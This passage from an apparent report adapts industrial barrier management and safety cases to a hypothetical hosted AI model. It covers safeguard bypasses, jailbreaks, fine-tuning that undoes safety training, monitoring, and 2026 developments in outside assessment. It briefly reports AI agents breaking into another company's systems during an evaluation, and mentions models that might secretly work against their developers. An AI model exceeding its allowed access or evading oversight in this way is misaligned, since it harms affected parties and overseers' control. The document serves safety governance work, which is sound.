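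A rise in reported near misses can therefore be a good sign. If managers reward low numbers, staff will report fewer near misses, whatever the condition of the barriers. PSA similarly complains that in companies whose managers are not committed, barrier management soon turns into a display of "how good we are".

### Bypasses and the rule for running without a barrier

Companies sometimes have to switch a barrier off, for example to repair it. Without a register, these temporary bypasses tend to become permanent. A bypass register lists every barrier that is off or weakened, the reason, who approved the bypass, when the barrier must be restored and what protects people in the meantime.

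PSA requires the temporary protection, called a compensating measure, to reduce the same risk in the same place as the missing barrier. An extra fire engine does not compensate for a depot's broken overfill switch, because the switch prevents spills and the fire engine only deals with them afterwards. Measuring the tank level by hand throughout the delivery might be an adequate substitute. PSA says companies need to work out some of these measures in advance. A supervisor who has to invent one during a delivery at night is under pressure to accept whatever keeps the plant going.

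Companies also need to look at all the weaknesses together, since several small ones can add up to a serious danger. Suppose each of the hosted model's three safeguards, which normally miss 10% of attempts, starts to miss 20%. If the safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that get past all three rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. Each team would see only its own miss rate double, so someone has to look at all three figures to notice the larger increase.

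### What weakens an AI safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum expects some of today's AI safeguards to become less effective or to need updating, even though they do not corrode. The hosted model's safeguards could deteriorate in at least six ways.

| Change | How it could weaken the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Model update | The new version refuses less often, or gives more useful help when a safeguard fails |
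| New attack method | A jailbreak appears that nobody had tested |
| Exemption for a trusted user | A laboratory keeps its looser limits after the project ends or the vetted scientist leaves |
| Retrained classifier | It catches the latest jailbreaks but misses older ones, or engineers loosen it to reduce false alarms |
| New tool | Web search finds material that the company had removed from the training data |
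| Misconfigured test environment | A model under test can reach outside systems that it should not be able to reach |

Model updates include changes that customers make. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. A company that measures refusals on its standard model therefore knows little about how a customer's version will behave.

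Developers switch off safeguards in test environments to find out what a model can do. The isolation of the test computer may then be the only barrier left, so one wrong setting can have the same effect as bypassing every barrier at once. A safety case written about customers can easily leave these environments out, because ordinary customers never use them.

Only new attack methods come entirely from outside the company. The other five changes follow from something the company does or permits, so it can require a check before each one. PSA asks for this kind of change control offshore, and includes changes of staff, working practices and contractors as well as equipment. For the hosted model, change control probably matters more than testing at fixed intervals, because a petrol valve that works one month is likely to work the next, while a classifier may have been changed or replaced in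 that time.

### A routine for the hosted model

The company could adapt each part of the offshore and chemical routine. The figures in this table are invented.

| Part of the routine | Petrol depot | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | The switch closes the valve before petrol reaches the vents | The classifier stops 90% of the test campaigns that get past the refusals, and blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations |
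| Owner | One manager for the switch, its wiring and the valve | One manager for the classifier, its settings and its exemptions |
| Proof test | Trip the switch, watch the valve close, and have a second person check that the switch is live again | Check every day that the classifier is connected; run new attack campaigns every month and after each change |
| Bypass register | Every device that is switched off or overridden | Every account, product and test environment that runs without a safeguard, with an end date |
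| Leading indicator | Percentage of devices that meet their standard when tested | Percentage of test campaigns that the safeguards stop |
| Lagging indicator | Number of spills and stuck gauges | Number of dangerous answers that reached a user, whoever found them |
| Rule for an impaired barrier | No deliveries without a working switch, unless somebody measures the level by hand | No answers on dangerous subjects without a working classifier |
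| Combined view | One list of weakened barriers for the whole depot | One list for all safeguards and products |

Several of these are harder to apply to the model than to the depot. A monthly test with the same jailbreaks soon loses its value, because the company retrains its safeguards on the jailbreaks it knows about. The indicator would keep improving while protection against new attacks stayed the same or got worse. The testers need some attacks that the safeguards' developers have never seen, and have to replace them once the developers learn about them. They should also keep the old attacks, to check that a retrained classifier still detects them.

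The lagging indicator is also weaker, because it leaves out the dangerous answers that nobody noticed. When HSE's comparison is applied to a depot, poor test results with no spills suggest that the tests measure the wrong thing, but at an AI company the same combination might only mean that nobody has noticed the misuse, so it should not reassure managers. Good test results with confirmed misuse are easier to interpret, since they suggest that the tests do not resemble real attacks.

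Near misses can fill part of the gap. If someone gets past the refusals and the classifier, and monitoring staff catch them just in time, the company can see which safeguards failed. It should investigate the case as seriously as if the person had succeeded. An engineer who discovers that the classifier was disconnected for an afternoon should report that too, even if no one exploited it. Paying outsiders who report jailbreaks serves the same purpose, provided the company counts the reports as well as fixing the faults.

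Exemptions for trusted users are bypasses that the company grants on purpose. The register should name the exempt scientists and the subjects they may ask about, and each exemption should expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise the number of exempt accounts will grow with every new customer, giving impostors more accounts to steal.

### When to stop

Losing a classifier for even one day can greatly increase the expected number of attacks if attackers learn about the outage. The layer calculation assumes that they do not. With ten attempts spread evenly over the year, it gives an increase of less than 3% in the year's expected number of attacks, and a company might decide on that basis to carry on. But if word spreads that previously blocked requests are now going through, and all ten people make their attempts that day, the expected number of attacks on that day is 0.001, ten times the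 normal figure for a whole year.

The company should therefore decide in advance what to do when a safeguard stops working, and make the response automatic where it can. Anthropic already passes some of Fable's blocked requests to an older model. The company could likewise send an older model every request about a dangerous subject while the hosted model's classifier is down, if a simple program can identify those requests. If not, the older model would have to answer every request. Either arrangement meets PSA's condition for a compensating measure better than asking the monitoring staff to be more alert, because the staff may rely on the classifier's output to decide where to look.

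Sometimes there is no adequate substitute for a weakened barrier. If testers find a jailbreak that works on all dangerous subjects, the company may have to withdraw the model until it can fix the problem. If it discovers that a test environment was not isolated, it should stop all tests that use the same settings, because they may have the same fault. It also has to decide who can order the work to restart. HSE gives such decisions to senior managers, but at Texas City senior managers were part of the problem. An AI company's managers would face the same pressure from customers and competitors, so there is a good case for requiring the agreement of someone who is not responsible for revenue.

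Test results vary by chance, so strict rules could stop the service when nothing is wrong with the classifier. A classifier that really stops 90% of campaigns will still stop 85 or fewer out of 100 in about one test in 14. HSE's approach to tolerances allows for this variation. The company could investigate below 90%, tighten the classifier below 85% and restrict access below 80%. It could change those limits if experience showed that they were too strict or too lenient, but it should not change them during an outage.

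### Safety cases that stay up to date

Barrier management produces a steady flow of results, and some of them will contradict the safety case. PSA tells companies to write down the assumptions behind their barriers in a form someone can follow up, because if one assumption fails, the conclusions that depend on it fail too. At most plants, people do this slowly and by hand.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed a faster method that borrows from the makers of self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case and sets a limit for each indicator. When an indicator crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that may no longer hold, and people decide whether to repair the system, revise the argument or restrict the model. Cârlan and colleagues tried the method on the template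 for cyber inability arguments, where the indicators would show, for example, that a model had become better at hacking than the argument allowed.

For the hosted model, the claim "the classifier misses no more than 10% of campaigns" would depend on the monthly tests, and the claim "every exempt account belongs to a vetted scientist" would depend on the bypass register. If an account passed its renewal date, the second claim would fail that day instead of at the next annual review. Frequent indicators would also help the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case. That developer has a month to make repairs, but the month starts only when it notices that the safeguards have weakened.

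Software can only check claims that someone has connected to a measurement. At Buncefield, an automatic system might have had records of when the switch was tested and that it passed. The system would still have shown the safety case as valid, because nobody had written down the claim that the lever was locked in place. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, especially where the possible harm is severe. The company therefore also needs people to look for missing claims, and near-miss reports are one of the best places to find them.

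## Writing the safety case and judging it

By now the company that runs the hosted model has a risk limit, a bowtie, failure rates, joint tests, a defined attacker and a register of bypasses. None of these alone shows that the model is safe enough to sell, so a safety case combines them into one argument that someone outside the company can check.

### From separate results to one argument

The argument starts with a top claim, which should specify a version of the model, a use, a period and a limit on the added risk. For example, the company might claim that selling access to version 4 through its own servers for the next six months adds less than a stated amount to the yearly risk of an attack that kills many people. "The hosted model is safe" would be a poor top claim, because nobody could say what would refute it.

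The company should next describe the context in which the claim holds, including the products, the types of account and the tools that the model can use. If the company later adds web search, the case no longer applies until somebody revises it. The context also includes operating limits that the company has to enforce, such as a rule that every laboratory's exemption expires after 90 days. The company should also list the hazards that the case leaves out, which here would include theft by a state and harm that the model causes of its own accord. Those hazards need their own cases.

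The company can then make one smaller claim for each line of the bowtie. The details below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who fit the company's description fail with ordinary accounts at least 99 times in 100 | 300 test campaigns against the complete system, with no success | Real attackers may be more patient than the testers | A jailbreak works on every dangerous subject and has no fix within a day |
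| Only vetted scientists get looser limits | Trial applications from fake laboratories; the bypass register | Reviewers may have been unusually careful during the trial | An impostor is found using an exempt account |
| Staff ban people who collect help in pieces before they have enough | Test accounts that spread their questions | Nobody knows how much real misuse the staff miss | Monitoring is down for more than an hour |
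| Criminal groups cannot copy the model's files | Mock break-ins by an outside team | New AI models may make small groups more capable | An intruder reaches the servers that hold the files |

The step from these four claims to the top claim is the weakest, because it still depends on guesses about how many people attack and how often they succeed. The company should state these guesses where a reviewer will see them and show how the result changes if each is ten times larger.

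Doubts about the claims also add up. If the company has 95% confidence in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. To have 95% confidence in all four, it could limit the chance of error in each to 1.25%. The first claim would then need about 440 clean campaigns instead of 300.

### Two ways to draw it

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. A small diamond marks a goal that still needs support. The hosted model's top claim would be the top goal, "argue over each line of the bowtie" would be the strategy, and the four claims in the table would be the goals below it. *Clear,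 Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

The other common notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. In it, the writer has to state an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the first row of the table, the argument would be that 300 clean campaigns are enough to support the claim if they resemble real attacks. A reviewer should examine that condition most closely, and a writer who attached the test results directly to the claim would have left it unstated.

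Feakins and her co-authors find this mistake in Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks. The template includes a claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and supports it with evidence but no argument.

### Who signs and who assesses

In British nuclear and offshore regulation, the duty-holder is responsible for its safety case even if a contractor writes it. At a nuclear site, the company has its safety case reviewed internally by people who did not work on it, and a safety committee advises on the most important proposals. ONR's inspectors then examine parts of the case in depth. Offshore operators must also have independent specialists verify the equipment that safety depends on.

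In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer shows that its design complies with a long list of detailed rules, and the regulator then certifies the design.

| | UK nuclear | UK offshore | US airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | That the risk is within limits and ALARP | That it has identified the major hazards and controls them | That the design meets each rule that applies |
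| Power before operation | ONR can refuse a licence, or refuse consent for the next stage of a project | The installation cannot operate until the regulator accepts the safety case | The design cannot enter service without a certificate |
| Power afterwards | ONR can order a shutdown | The regulator can prohibit work; the operator must follow its own case and review it at least every five years | The regulator can order changes or ground the fleet |

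An American aircraft manufacturer that meets every rule is entitled to its certificate, unless some feature makes the aircraft unsafe. This makes decisions predictable, but regulators can write such rules only after long experience with similar designs. When a design has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, regulators write special conditions for it. Nearly every feature of a large AI model would need a special condition.

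Detailed rules do not remove the need for judgement either. Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX's flight-control software rested on an assumption about pilots, and the American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A written argument gives the assessor more scope to challenge such an assumption, and the writer more scope to defend a conclusion that everyone had already reached.

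### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

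Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified, and BAE did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The safety case also rated fuel leaks as improbable, although the fleet had about 40 a year.

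Several of these failings would be easy to spot in an AI company's safety case. The table also includes failings that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases generally.

| Warning sign | How it might look for the hosted model |
|---|---|
| The decision came before the analysis | The launch date was public before the tests began, and nobody had said what result would delay it |
| A clean record replaces evidence | "No attack has ever involved our model" |
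| Hazards are still open at sign-off | The line for stolen files reads "to be assessed" |
| Ratings contradict the company's own records | Jailbreaks are "rare", but the company pays for several reports a week |
| The independent assessor read only a summary | The assessor never saw the failed campaigns |
| The people who run the system had no part in it | Nobody asked the monitoring staff what they miss |
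| The document is too long to use | It runs to 300 pages, and no manager can name the two weakest safeguards |
| Nobody opens it after approval | It describes a classifier that the company has since replaced |

A checklist cannot prove that a case is sound, and a company that knows the list can avoid the visible signs of a weak one. The first row is the hardest to fake if the company must give its assessor the pass mark before testing starts.

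Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to stop their writers from assuming safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the first papers to propose the method for advanced AI, briefly suggested that reviewers look at a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and her co-authors object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that bodies including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is not a strong reason against using the two together. Paying a second team to argue that the hosted model is dangerous would be a sensible protection against the assumption of safety that undermined the Nimrod case.

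### Does a case written at release come too late?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. In established practice, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. In most AI versions, the developer trains a model, tests it, finds no unacceptable danger and argues that release is safe.

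They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because the engines passed the final tests. An AI developer also makes early decisions that affect safety, such as what to remove from the training data, or whether to use a design whose reasoning people cannot read. A safety case that starts with the finished model leaves out these decisions.

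The critique also challenges AI researchers' practice of justifying safety cases by their use in dangerous industries. If the AI version keeps none of the techniques those industries use, their experience no longer supports it. The point is fair, but that experience is weaker support than it sounds, since there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents even in those industries.

The York researchers also question how AI safety cases define the hazard. Clymer et al. (2024) consider only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard well before it does that much harm, and the definition does not specify when a developer has to start dealing with it.

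Their own outline starts from the goal that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers the danger that a model helps with weapons of mass harm and the danger that it hides aims its developers did not intend. For each, the developer must argue that it has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The outline shows where design decisions belong in the argument. But its evidence comes from published research on different systems, so it does not show whether a developer could complete such a case for a real model.

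Clymer and his co-authors deliberately focused on deployment decisions, and said that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted design, training and the addition of safeguards as development. The York criticism therefore applies better to the worked examples that followed than to Buhl and colleagues' definition.

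A defender of release-stage cases could add that AI developers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from its training, whereas an engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave. This is a good reason for a safety case to rely heavily on tests of the finished model, but not to ignore earlier decisions. Removing dangerous documents from training data, for example, is a design choice with measurable effects.

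An incident in July 2026 also supports the York side. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, which a safety case limited to customer use would not have covered. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and similarly concluded that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

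### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, doubts that companies should make safety cases the centre of their public reporting. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that asking researchers to show why a model is safe will distort their judgement. He adds that the distortion will be worse if the company would release the model anyway, because the document then mainly serves to make the company look good.

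Greenblatt prefers a risk report, which gathers the evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and dangers that the evidence cannot rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk is. Since informed people disagree widely about AI risk, he thinks they will learn more from the evidence than from one company's conclusion.

The main objection, which Greenblatt addresses himself, is that a risk report can make scarce evidence sound like permission to continue. A company with little evidence cannot show in a safety case that its model is safe, which suggests that it should stop. In a risk report, the same company might say that it found no compelling evidence of danger. Companies can also avoid looking for such evidence. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety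 cases and doubts that a bad safety case would alarm anyone enough to stop a release. As a compromise, he proposes putting an attempted safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it.

Feakins and her co-authors reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that merely confirms a decision. A proper safety case, they say, collects evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good account of how companies should write safety cases, but Greenblatt is predicting what they will do in practice. The Nimrod safety case supports his prediction, because it went wrong despite the industry's standards, experienced engineers and an independent adviser. His own proposal is also vulnerable because, as he admits, companies could pressure staff to play down concerns in a risk report.

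For the hosted model, his compromise seems the best of these options. The company still has to explain why it thinks the risk is below the limit, and readers get the evidence against that claim in the same document. Outside reviewers would also check what the company had blacked out and say publicly whether they had seen enough to judge.

### Practice in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published the guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They recommend tamper-proof records of agents' activity and live monitoring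 that automatically pauses a training run when something goes wrong.

The guidelines also cover who decides. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, written dissents, a full account of residual risk, and public disclosure afterwards. Written dissents directly address the Nimrod problem, since someone has to argue in advance that the plan will fail. thezvi welcomes the list but would also let the board and ordinary technical staff say no. He doubts that completing every item would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

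By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a safety review before each new stage. This partly does what the York researchers asked for. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An assessor would want to know when those reviews are compulsory.

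Anthropic's approach is closer to Greenblatt's. The policy it adopted in February 2026 relies on risk reports, the first of which covered catastrophic risks one at a time in 104 pages. The reports inform decisions about releasing models but do not automatically determine them. Greenblatt would ideally have outsiders write the report while working inside the company with an employee's access.

Outside assessment is growing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI named four organisations to examine its work. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending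 on the task, the organisations can see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers.

These assessors still lack an agreed standard to judge against. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Industry standards would help AI developers, who the York researchers say have no established rules from which to derive specific safety requirements. But companies that write their own standard may choose one they already meet.

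### What an assessor can compel

OpenAI links its outside assessments to the White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September 2026. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor cannot use it to regain access that a company has cut off.

Illinois has an audit law, SB 315. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that in June OpenAI asked for a similar federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". In September, the company said its proposed international standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's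 *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

An audit can show whether a company kept its promises. Greenblatt considers current safety policies weak and vague, and a company with promises like that could pass an audit with a poor safety case.

| Assessor | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop a release or start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, for a reactor | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's four outside assessors | Only what OpenAI has agreed to give | No |
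| An auditor under the White House accord | Only what the company agrees to give | No |
| CAISI, under OpenAI's proposal | Yes, for mandatory tests | No |
| A court | Yes, once someone has sued | Yes, if it grants an order |

State governments have begun to turn to the courts. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards, and California sued OpenAI in November. A court can act more forcefully than any of the assessors, but a judge has to rule on the law and the alleged harm, which is different from deciding whether a technical argument is sound.

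An assessor without legal powers can still refuse to endorse a case and explain why in public, if its contract allows this. Before it starts, it should settle what it may see, what it may publish, and how much the company may remove, because a right to publish is of little use if the company can withhold the failed tests.

According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, with common measures of how well they can monitor a model. That would move the burden of proof to the start of development, where the York researchers want it. Someone would still need the authority to reject a developer's evidence. A company could grant that authority by contract, promising not to train or release a model without its assessor's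 agreement, but it might then fall behind rivals that made no such promise. OpenAI gave the same reason for wanting common standards, citing what it had lost by pausing in September.
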